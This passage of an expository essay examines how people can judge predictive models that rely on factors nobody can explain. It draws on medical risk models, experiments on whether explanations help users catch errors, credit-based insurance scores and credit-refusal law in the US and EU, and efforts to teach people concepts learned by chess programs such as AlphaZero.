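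A second test of the survivors, with the same pass rates, would leave about 40 real factors and 2 spurious ones, provided that a spurious factor's success in the first test doesn't make it any more likely to pass the second. Roughly 94 per cent of the remaining factors would then be real, which would satisfy even the hospital in the example above, but the two tests would have rejected about ten real factors. The result depends heavily on the starting share of real factors. If only 5 of the 1,000 candidates had been real, two tests would have raised the share to only about 62 per cent.

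The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, and they may not be. The asthma factor, for example, would pass at any number of hospitals if they all treated asthmatics early and intensively. Suppose that 20 of the 47 spurious factors that passed the first test did so because of a practice that all the hospitals share. All 20 would pass the second test too, and the share of real factors would rise to only about 65 per cent. More data of the same kind wouldn't help after that. A third test would lower the share slightly, to about 64 per cent, because it would reject a few more real factors and hardly any spurious ones.

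A change in treatment would reveal the flaw in the asthma factor. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they go to intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent is right about every hospital in the data. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send asthmatics home, four times as many of them die.

An overseer can run several kinds of test without knowing why a factor works, and each has blind spots.

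| Test | What the overseer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Checks the predictions on new cases, preferably from another place | Spurious patterns that the new place shares, such as early care for asthmatics |
| Changed conditions | Checks whether the predictions hold with, say, a different scanner or different recording habits | Any condition that nobody thought to vary |
| Intervention | Changes the factor, or the treatment that goes with it, and observes the outcome | Effects of anything it would be impossible or unethical to change |
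| Trial of the outcome | Assigns people at random to decisions made with or without the model, and compares the results | Rare harms, harms to small groups, and changes after the trial ends |

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much the choice of new data matters. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right 94.0 per cent of the time on unseen posts from the same collection, but only 57.3 per cent of the time on web pages about the same subjects. The classifier had relied on clues peculiar to the collection, such as the names of people who posted often. After the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the original collection but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone who tested only on the original collection would therefore have chosen the version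 that did worse on the web pages.

Experiments that change a factor can also mislead. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks that careful validation and experiments do much more to make a system understandable than a detailed account of how it works. He gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because they tend to have higher incomes. He would reject the factor, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. A lender could confirm this by giving suits to a random group of applicants and checking whether they repaid more often. But if they didn't, that would show only that clothes don't cause repayment and that applicants could exploit the model. Clothes could still help predict repayment, just as a thermometer reading indicates a fever without causing it.

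In the asthma case, no one can give people asthma, so a test would have to change their care instead. But an overseer would only think of doing that after suspecting that care explained the pattern. So although people can run these tests without understanding the factor, choosing what to vary often requires at least a guess about why it works. Caruana and colleagues also note that it usually isn't ethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

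A trial can measure outcomes without anyone knowing the cause, but it can miss a harm that falls on few people. Suppose a trial puts 5,000 pneumonia patients in each group, including 100 asthmatics, and about 550 patients in the ordinary group die. If the model sends all the asthmatics in its group home, the invented death rates above imply 15 extra deaths. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, and it would disappear if the model's decisions saved 15 other patients. Counting deaths among the asthmatics separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to do it.

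### Does seeing the factors help people catch errors?

People can catch a bad factor by intuition only if they notice it. In experiments, showing people how a model works often hasn't helped them do so, and has sometimes made things worse.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the formula that produced the predictions. The simplest version used two factors, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced because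 it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-factor formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. However, they followed those estimates on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of an eight-factor model. People who could see a formula also corrected the price of the apartment with three bathrooms less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and used prices lowered to typical American levels.

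The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they heard anything about the model. Those who later saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes for the earlier results. The numbers in the formula might have distracted people from the odd apartment, and people who had just worked out the model's prediction might have stayed close to it.

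A fourth experiment tested the distraction idea with 800 people, who no longer had to guess the model's prediction. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less than those who didn't. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. This makes distraction the better-supported explanation, though the experiment doesn't rule out that the other one also contributes.

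The factors in these experiments were easy to understand, since everyone knows what a bathroom is and why it adds to the price. The participants understood the formula well enough to predict its outputs, but still missed a mistake they could have explained. They were members of the public with little at stake, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom immediately. The researchers had used the visible formula to work out which apartments it would misprice. Seeing how a model works may therefore be more useful to someone looking for faults than to someone working through a list of cases.

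People who look for faults still have to know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to a picture switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time. They then explained the networks' answers using saliency maps, concept vectors, and lists of the training pictures that had most influenced an answer.

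Some explanations could reveal the tag or the stripes to a researcher who already suspected them. All the methods did worse on the blur, which is hard to see. The concept vectors exposed a signal only if someone had thought to test for that concept, and comparing the other concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong. The saliency maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag even in networks that didn't use it.

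Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants heard about possible spurious signals beforehand and others didn't. These were the median ratings for the classifiers that relied on a spurious signal:

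| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is still neutral. Only people who had both a warning and concept vectors tended to reject the faulty classifier. This is compatible with the wolf experiment, because the students there knew about spurious patterns from their courses, and 12 of the 27 had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation.

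*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when no one knows the spurious signal in advance, and concludes that some may be effective. But the method measures the explanations themselves, and a person might still overlook a clue they contain.

Explanations can help when the factors are easy to judge. In the experiment with posts about religion, Ribeiro and colleagues showed ordinary people which words had influenced the two versions of the classifier, and most picked the version that did better on the web pages. Other participants crossed out words they thought had nothing to do with religion. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, and after three rounds the retrained classifier did much better on the web pages. Neither group needed technical knowledge, because anyone can see that a stranger's name is a poor guide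 to whether a post is about atheism, but a doctor would have no similarly obvious way to judge the skin cancer factor.

### The precedent of aspirin and lithium

Doctors already use many treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some philosophers of medicine conclude that we should not demand explanations from AI systems. They argue that choosing a simple system over an unexplained one that makes better diagnoses leads to avoidable deaths.

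Medical history also gives good reasons to distrust explanations, because plausible ones have led people to harmful treatments, and it took trials to correct them. For many years, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers also expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped their trial early after more people taking the supplements than in the comparison group had developed cancer and died.

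However, the comparison supports testing treatments rather than trusting any factor that predicts well. In a randomised drug trial, researchers decide at random who receives the drug and then record what happens to the patients. This is a trial of the outcome, the strongest test in the first table above. Researchers had only shown that the asthma factor predicted deaths in old records. If they judged drugs by comparing patients who happened to take them with patients who didn't, they would make similar mistakes, because doctors choose who gets which drug. The comparison with lithium would fit much better for an AI system that had improved patients' outcomes in randomised trials.

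Defenders of unexplained systems might rightly point out that the asthma model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake was using this prediction to decide who needed care. But the people who planned to use the model that way discovered the problem by reading a rule, whereas a test on new patients from the same hospitals would have reassured them.

The argument also assumes that an accurate prediction will lead to a good result. Critics answer that a doctor has to act on the prediction, and may ignore a system that seems mysterious or follow it when it is wrong. They say a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do patients more good. That is possible, but the apartment experiments offer little support for it. The people who saw the simple formula made no better use of its advice, and on average everyone would have done better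 by copying the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. Only trials with real doctors and patients that compare the same system with and without its explanations could settle how often this happens.

People also don't always have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Caruana and colleagues tested their method on hospital readmissions, with nearly 200,000 patients for training and almost 4,000 factors. It ranked patients correctly 78.3 per cent of the time, practically the same as the best of the less readable methods they tried. This was possible because the data were a table of named factors, such as drugs and test results. When the data are raw pixels, as in the tissue samples from the previous section, the loss of accuracy can be much larger.

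Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a more general defence in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people can be justified in believing an unexplained system's output if the process that produces it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. As evidence of reliability, they look for technical checks, tests of whether the results hold up under different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that what a doctor should do with a reliable result is a separate ethical question.

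That account describes fairly well how people come to trust unfamiliar instruments. Its weakness is that reliability depends on the conditions of use. The asthma model would have passed the technical checks and built up an excellent record as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics as before. Experts would have caught the problem, but only because they understood asthma. For the skin cancer factor, Durán and Jongsma's approach would have to rely on the other kinds of evidence, which the asthma model could also have supplied.

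A popular compromise lets unexplained systems advise people but not decide for them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. The compromise makes sense if the doctor can add information that the system doesn't have. It offers much less protection if the doctor must spot a bad factor by looking at it, because people rarely managed this in the experiments.

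Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, suggests that people may expect too much from explanations of AI decisions. When a judge gives reasons for a lenient sentence, nobody expects an account of the judge's brain. It is enough to hear that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to help him reform. Zerilli argues that an explanation of an AI system's decision can often be enough too, even if it leaves out most of the calculation, provided it has a similar form and tracks the system's behavior.

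This works for the judge because people already accept that remorse can be a reason for leniency. An explanation of the same form for the hospital's system would be "The system treats skin cancer as a sign of lower risk and is trying to find the patients at highest risk." That may describe the system's behaviour perfectly, but a patient whom the hospital sent home because of an old skin cancer could not tell from it whether the hospital had a good reason. A successful trial would give her part of an answer by showing that patients did better overall when doctors used the system, but it would not show that she did better or that her skin cancer was a fair basis for the decision.

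## How law treats factors that predict but make no sense

Since the 1990s, car insurers in the United States have set prices partly by a score based on a customer's credit record, which includes late payments, debts and applications for new loans. They use the score to estimate how much the customer will cost them in claims, not to predict whether the customer will pay the premiums. Nobody can fully explain why the score predicts claims, but customers with low scores usually pay more.

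The scores do predict claims. In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, analysed a year of records from five companies that together had 27 per cent of the market. It sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest group as on the highest, and still 1.7 times as much after the agency adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors. However, most drivers in the lowest group made no collision claim that year, since there were only 12 such claims for every hundred cars.

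### The search for an explanation

Many things could explain why credit scores predict car insurance claims. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully. Worry about debt may distract drivers. People with low scores may share a car, which puts more miles on it, skip repairs, or claim for small dents that a richer driver would pay for out of pocket.

The FTC could test only the idea about repairs. If it were right, scores would matter less for newer cars, which haven't had time to wear out. Among cars from 1992 or earlier, drivers with the lowest scores were 1.81 times as risky as those with the highest. The figure was 1.64 for cars from 1993 to 1996 and 1.68 for newer ones. So repairs may explain a little of the link but not most of it. The agency concluded that it didn't have enough evidence to choose among the explanations.

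Consumer groups found this outrageous. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that if insurers didn't have to show a connection, they could price policies by hair colour. A rule based only on predictive power would allow that, but only if hair colour predicted claims.

American insurance law comes close to such a rule. Its guiding idea is that a price is fair if it matches the customer's expected cost. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat reviewed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings for *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) to find out why insurers' use of credit scores was so controversial anyway. Most regulators came to accept that the scores predicted claims but kept asking why they did. At a 2009 hearing in Florida, an actuary who had co-written an industry study replied that nobody could answer that question for any risk factor, since past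 accidents don't cause future accidents either.

He had a point, but anyone can think of a reason why a driver with three crashes might have a fourth. The regulators wanted a plausible story of that kind, and Kiviat found that their verdict depended on which one they believed. Insurers favoured the story that irresponsible people both neglect their bills and drive badly, and many lawmakers were willing to let such people pay more. In a rival story, people with little money have low scores and also have to claim for damage that others can afford to repair themselves. Lawmakers who believed this one tended to think the higher price unfair, although the scores predict claims equally well in both stories.

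Lawmakers could not settle why low credit scores predicted insurance claims, so they looked at why people had low scores. A model law, which 29 states adopted at least in part, listed circumstances in which insurers should make an exception, including serious illness, divorce, a death in the close family, identity theft, military deployment overseas and losing a job for three months or more. Several lenders' checks on a person's credit record in a short time can also lower a score. Lawmakers saw that comparing mortgages was sensible, so states had insurers count such checks by mortgage lenders as one.

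When Kiviat wrote, every state restricted the scores but only four banned them. A ban would have raised prices for people with high scores, and insurers told voters so. In 2006, they spent $5 million to defeat a ballot measure in Oregon.

The exceptions apply whether or not they improve the predictions. A widow who fell behind on her bills after her husband's death may be just as likely to make a claim as anyone else with her score, but lawmakers exempted her because they didn't think she deserved to pay more. They could do this without knowing why the scores work because the scores are based on familiar events, such as missed payments. It would be hard to do the same for a factor with no human name that a network had found in raw data.

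The public seems to judge such factors similarly. In the national survey on car insurance and lending in Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, Americans drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that all of them predicted claims or defaults.

### What a refused applicant learns

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 entitles anyone refused credit by an American lender to an "adverse action notice" with the specific reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. A separate law on credit reports requires a notice from anyone who uses a report against a person, including insurers, landlords and employers (Federal Register, 2024).

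The regulation that implements ECOA includes a sample form that lists 24 reasons, such as "no credit file" and "length of employment". Most lenders use reasons from the form because using it properly protects them legally. The official commentary adds that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

A real scoring system from around 1980, which Selbst and Barocas take from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, shows what can go wrong. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months. They got 30 points after six months and only 27 after a year and a half, and they couldn't get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Suppose an applicant has lived in her flat for two years and scores 190 points in total, when she needs 200. Her notice might read:

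> We are unable to approve your application. Principal reason: length of residence.

This is true, and the reason is on the official form. She will probably conclude that she should stay where she is and apply again next year, but she would still get 27 points for her residence then. If she had moved last month, she would have had 39, and a total of 202. Even if the lender showed her the whole table of points, she wouldn't know why someone who has just moved should be a better risk than someone who has been settled for two years.

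Taylor also imagined a system with eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. A better result on any of the eight would have changed the decision, so all eight are equally good reasons. The official advice is that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the lender has to leave out at least half of them. The scoring doesn't determine which ones to leave out.

Congress hoped the notices would also discourage discrimination. They do make it harder for a lender to refuse people openly because of race. But a lender who deliberately uses a stand-in for race can honestly give the stand-in as the reason. And an applicant who sees only her own notice can't tell whether the lender refuses black applicants more often than white ones.

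The duty to give reasons still applies when a lender uses a complicated model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA against many lenders, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the act and the regulation still require reasons, so a lender that argues its model is too complex is still taking a legal risk.

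### Allowing only factors that make sense

Some legal scholars would deal with strange factors before anyone has to explain them to an applicant. If a model puts a protected group, such as a racial group, at a disadvantage, Pauline Kim would restrict it to factors with an intuitive link to the outcome. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich reach a similar conclusion by imagining an employer whose model picks applicants by their taste in music. In the example, musical taste predicts job performance, but both differ between a protected group and everyone else. If the employer can't explain what music has to do with the job, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have courts presume that the model is using musical taste as a stand-in for membership of the group.

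The proposal puts the burden on the party that chose the factor and has the data, which seems reasonable. Selbst and Barocas object that the presumption may be false. Some unknown trait could affect both people's taste in music and how well they work. The factor would then be strange but legitimate, and the employer would lose because nobody had yet thought of the trait.

One can test the presumption without explaining why the factor predicts. If musical taste predicted performance only because it revealed who belonged to the group, it would not predict differences in performance between members of the same group. The FTC ran this kind of check on credit scores and found that they predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group. It also measured how far the scores stood in for race. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African American drivers by 10 per cent. When the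 agency added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model, so that the scores no longer stood in for those factors, the rise was 8.9 per cent. It attributed the difference, 1.1 percentage points, to the scores acting as a proxy.

That is good evidence against the idea that credit scores are merely a proxy for race, but it isn't a full defence of them. Some lawmakers argued that African Americans had low scores partly because banks had long shut them out of ordinary credit. A factor can reflect that history even if it also predicts claims within each group. The check also requires data on race, which insurers say they don't collect.

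American bank regulators have also leaned towards intuition. In 2011, the Federal Reserve advised banks to have experts "check the intuition behind the outcomes" of their models, and it later recommended that each factor in a lending model have a clear connection with creditworthiness. In April 2026, it replaced the 2011 document with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents but does cover other AI models, which would include most credit scoring. The OCC, one of the three regulators, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, as its *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced.

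Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the three agencies as saying that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it. A bank can therefore ignore whatever the guidance recommends about strange factors, although it still has to obey the laws against discrimination.

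### Asking how the model came about

Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document what they wanted the model to predict, what data they collected, which alternatives they tried, and why they chose as they did. The documents would also explain how people use the results, since one lender might reject everyone above a certain risk while another has a loan officer look at the doubtful cases. A developer could publish the documents, as American agencies do with environmental impact statements, or keep them private until a court or regulator asks for them.

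Selbst and Barocas illustrate the difference with a lender that uses social media data. The data predict who will repay, but journalists discover that the model refuses black applicants more often, and some of those applicants sue. Under American discrimination law, a practice that harms one race more than others can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm, unless the business can show that it needs the practice and that no equally effective alternative would do less harm. Selbst and Barocas assume that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, which regulators have since disputed. The applicants' lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with credit. She can only answer that the two are connected in the data. If courts required an intuitive link, the lender would lose at this point.

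With documentation, the engineer might show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that the data narrowed the gap between black and white applicants. In that case, a strict rule against strange factors would have kept the gap wider. Or the documents might show that more sensible factors worked equally well but cost too much to measure. Selbst and Barocas rightly find this second defence harder to assess, because a lender could describe almost any alternative as too expensive.

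Such records are most useful for finding out whether the developers had a better option. The FTC's report, for example, describes the agency's attempts to build a credit score that predicted claims well but differed less between racial groups. The agency left out the influence of race, fitted one model to white customers only, and gave less weight to the items that differed most between groups. None of these attempts succeeded. An insurer could cite these failures in its defence without knowing why credit predicts claims, and a critic could propose an approach that the agency hadn't tried.

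But the engineer's documents still don't explain why the social media data predict repayment, so the lender can't tell from them when the data will stop predicting it. The hospital that planned to send asthmatics home could have kept perfect records of how it built its model and still made the same mistake. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with good documentation.

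### Europe's right to an explanation

European law gives people a broader right, though it may not be more useful when the factor is strange. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

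The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the assessment, told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert for the Austrian court recommended that the firm hand over its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of other people's scores, so that she could check them.

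The Court of Justice, however, ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The explanation is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step qualifies, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the firm believes this would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

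The Court added that, for a credit profile like hers, the Austrian court might find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the smallest-change explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. It works well for an inscrutable model because nobody has to follow the whole calculation. But if the factor is nonintuitive, it leaves the applicant in about the same position as the American notice does. She could correct a wrong address but not argue that her street is irrelevant to whether she pays her phone bill.

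Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them, or to help a person make one. The right covers decisions with serious effects in areas that the act treats as high-risk. These include credit, life insurance and health insurance, but not car insurance. The explanation must set out the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the act doesn't clearly require it to include the reason a factor predicts anything.

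Under the act that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but it would postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk. An organisation might therefore argue that the right in Article 86 has no practical effect until that definition applies.

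Wachter has since raised a different problem, which an explanation can't solve. Discrimination law protects people on the basis of traits such as race, sex and religion. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, she argues that algorithms also sort people into groups that nobody would recognise, for instance by how they click or scroll. People don't know they belong to such a group, so they can't find other members or campaign together. They also can't change a trait they can't identify, which makes it much like one they were born with. She argues that the law should protect people from harm based on such traits too.

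This describes the harm persuasively, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Any model that scores people sorts them into unnamed groups, and many of these groupings are harmless. A court would need a way to identify the harmful ones. If it did so by asking whether a grouping makes sense, it would bring back the intuitive-link requirement and its problems.

### What the applicant can do with the reason

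When a factor makes no intuitive sense, a legal right to reasons is most useful for catching errors in the data. A driver who learns that a bankruptcy raised her premium can point out that she has never been bankrupt, without knowing why bankruptcy predicts claims. But if the record is correct and the factor is spurious, she can't find that out from the notice.

The right does little for the other tasks of oversight if an applicant has to act alone. The applicant with two years in her flat knew the true reason for her refusal and would still have predicted the wrong result for her next application. Judging whether a factor is acceptable requires comparing many decisions, as the FTC did, and regulators are far better placed to do that than applicants. An applicant can challenge the facts about herself, but she can't say much about their relevance when the lender can't either.

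People can do more about such factors together than alone. Kiviat notes that the notices told drivers their prices had suddenly risen because of their credit scores. State regulators learned of the practice partly from complaints about those rises, and the hearings and exceptions followed, although nobody had established why the scores worked. Drivers with low credit scores were as artificial a group as any that Wachter describes, but they could point to their scores as the reason for the rises. A notice that cited a direction in a network's internal activity would give them much less to base a complaint on.

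## Teaching grandmasters a concept found inside a chess engine

A lender that doesn't know why social media data predict repayment can't explain it to an applicant. But if a machine has found something real, people may be able to learn it from the machine. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, worked on this in the 1980s using chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain.

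### Perfect play without reasons

A computer can solve a small endgame completely by working backwards from every possible checkmate. This produces a database that gives the outcome, the number of moves to the end and the best move for every position. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes such a database for king and two bishops against king and queen, which covers about a hundred million positions. A player who consults it can avoid every mistake without understanding why any move is right.

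To see how well experts could understand the moves, Michie and Hayes-Michie sent one of the longest solutions to thirteen grandmasters and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three responded, and all three asked that their comments stay private. Earlier, A. J. Roycroft, whom the report calls the world's foremost endgame scholar, had studied another ending, two bishops against a knight, and mastered part of it.

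Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to build software that could teach experts subjects too complicated for anyone to master unaided. They also thought it dangerous to automate jobs such as air traffic control unless people as well as computers could interpret the rules.

Michie's idea of a "human window" helps explain why the database is of so little use to a player. Any method of playing an endgame uses some mixture of memory and calculation. The database needs a huge amount of memory but hardly any calculation. A program that knows only the rules of chess and searches every continuation needs little memory but far more calculation than a person could do. People can use only the methods in between, which keep both memory and calculation within human limits. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (Van Emden and Vellino) analyses this trade-off for chess endgames, and *Explanatory machine learning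 for sequential human teaching* (2022) applies the same two limits to rules that machines have learned.

### A test for explanations

Michie also proposed a way to tell whether a machine had explained anything. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out his three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, as most modern systems' predictions do. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the data.

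Muggleton and colleagues ran what they describe as the first successful demonstration of the ultra-strong criterion. They gave 43 cognitive science students some facts about an invented branch of chemistry and asked which pairs of substances were "exothermic". Under the hidden rule, a pair was exothermic if a chain of two links joined them through a third substance, just as a grandparent is linked to a grandchild through a parent. A program called Metagol had learned the rule from a few examples.

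Twenty-two students, about half the class, first tried to find the rule from the same examples. Thirteen wrote down an attempt, and one got it right. The 21 who didn't write down a correct rule averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the concept, then 5.24 on a similar set after reading Metagol's rule. The rest of the class saw the rule without trying to find it first and averaged 4.33, so practice probably doesn't account for most of the gain.

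This is good evidence that people can use a rule they couldn't have found. But the chemistry was invented, so there was no reason why a chain of two links should make a pair exothermic, and the students still passed Michie's test. People could also pass with a real factor that was still nonintuitive, and the test wouldn't show whether that factor would still be predictive when conditions changed.

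A rule may be easier to use when people recognise the concept it defines. In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students read rules that defined family relations without naming them. Students who worked out that one rule meant "grandparent" scored 6.56 out of 7 on questions about it, while those who gave it a wrong name scored 5.04. Recognising the concept may have helped, or students who were better at using rules may also have been better at naming them. If recognition does help, machine-only concepts will be harder to teach, because people have no names for them.

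Teaching can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. One of the machine's rules for winning in two moves was, in effect, to leave yourself with two open pairs and your opponent with none. A player can check that by looking at the board. Without the idea of a pair, the same rule would be to make a move after which your opponent can neither win at once nor stop you from winning on your next turn. To follow that version, a player has to imagine every reply.

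Ai and colleagues turned Michie's window into two measurable limits, on how complicated a rule is and how much a person must keep in mind while applying it. People whose rules stayed within the limits did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those whose rules exceeded them did significantly worse. Turning a machine's knowledge into rules is therefore not enough for people to learn from it. Ai and colleagues note that early programs condensed chess endgames into decision trees so complicated that chess experts struggled to understand them.

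### Looking for concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its knowledge is not written down as rules that people could read. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those suggestions to explore how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network had developed close counterparts of many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players lack and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

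Schut and colleagues first had to decide which layers of the network to search. They fed it positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the internal activity varied in. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In the layer that proposes moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. They took the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games might contain ideas missing from human games, and searched those two layers. The difference is only a rough sign, since games can differ in many ways without containing a new idea.

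To find advanced ideas, the researchers picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the chess rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Suppose it prefers a line because the line makes White's pieces more active. A concept vector for active pieces should then give higher scores to the positions along the preferred line than to those along the rejected ones. Schut and colleagues ran this reasoning backwards by looking for a vector v that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

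minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j.

Here z⁺(t) is the network's internal activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is its activity after t moves of a line that AlphaZero rejected at step j. Minimising the sum of the sizes of the entries favours a sparse vector, in which most entries are zero. With only these constraints, the answer would be a useless vector of all zeros, so a working version has to require the preferred line to score higher by some margin.

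A small example with invented numbers shows how this picks out a concept. Suppose a layer has three units, and the margin is 1. The preferred line's activity minus the rejected line's is (1, 2, 0) in one comparison and (−1, 2, 3) in another. Only the second unit is higher on the preferred line both times. Of the vectors that meet the margin in both comparisons, (0, 0.5, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, and it gives a difference of exactly 1 each time. With thousands of units and many comparisons, a person couldn't find the vector by eye, but a computer can find it efficiently.

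Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because AlphaZero's preference between them might be arbitrary. The method assumes that one concept motivates each plan and that the network represents it as a single direction, so it will miss concepts that don't fit this description.

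### Which concepts survived

Many of the vectors were useless for teaching because they represented ideas that players already knew or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by trying to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected more positions in which the same vector separated preferred lines from rejected ones, and called these positions prototypes. The student was the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the final version's first choice in less than 20 per cent of the test positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

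Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught them something about good chess in general as well as the concept.

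This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, but that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. The candidates came from an optimisation procedure, and many may have been noise. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the student, so the filter may also have removed ideas that even weak versions of AlphaZero already used. Every student was also a network of the same design as its teacher, so we can infer little from this about what a person could learn.

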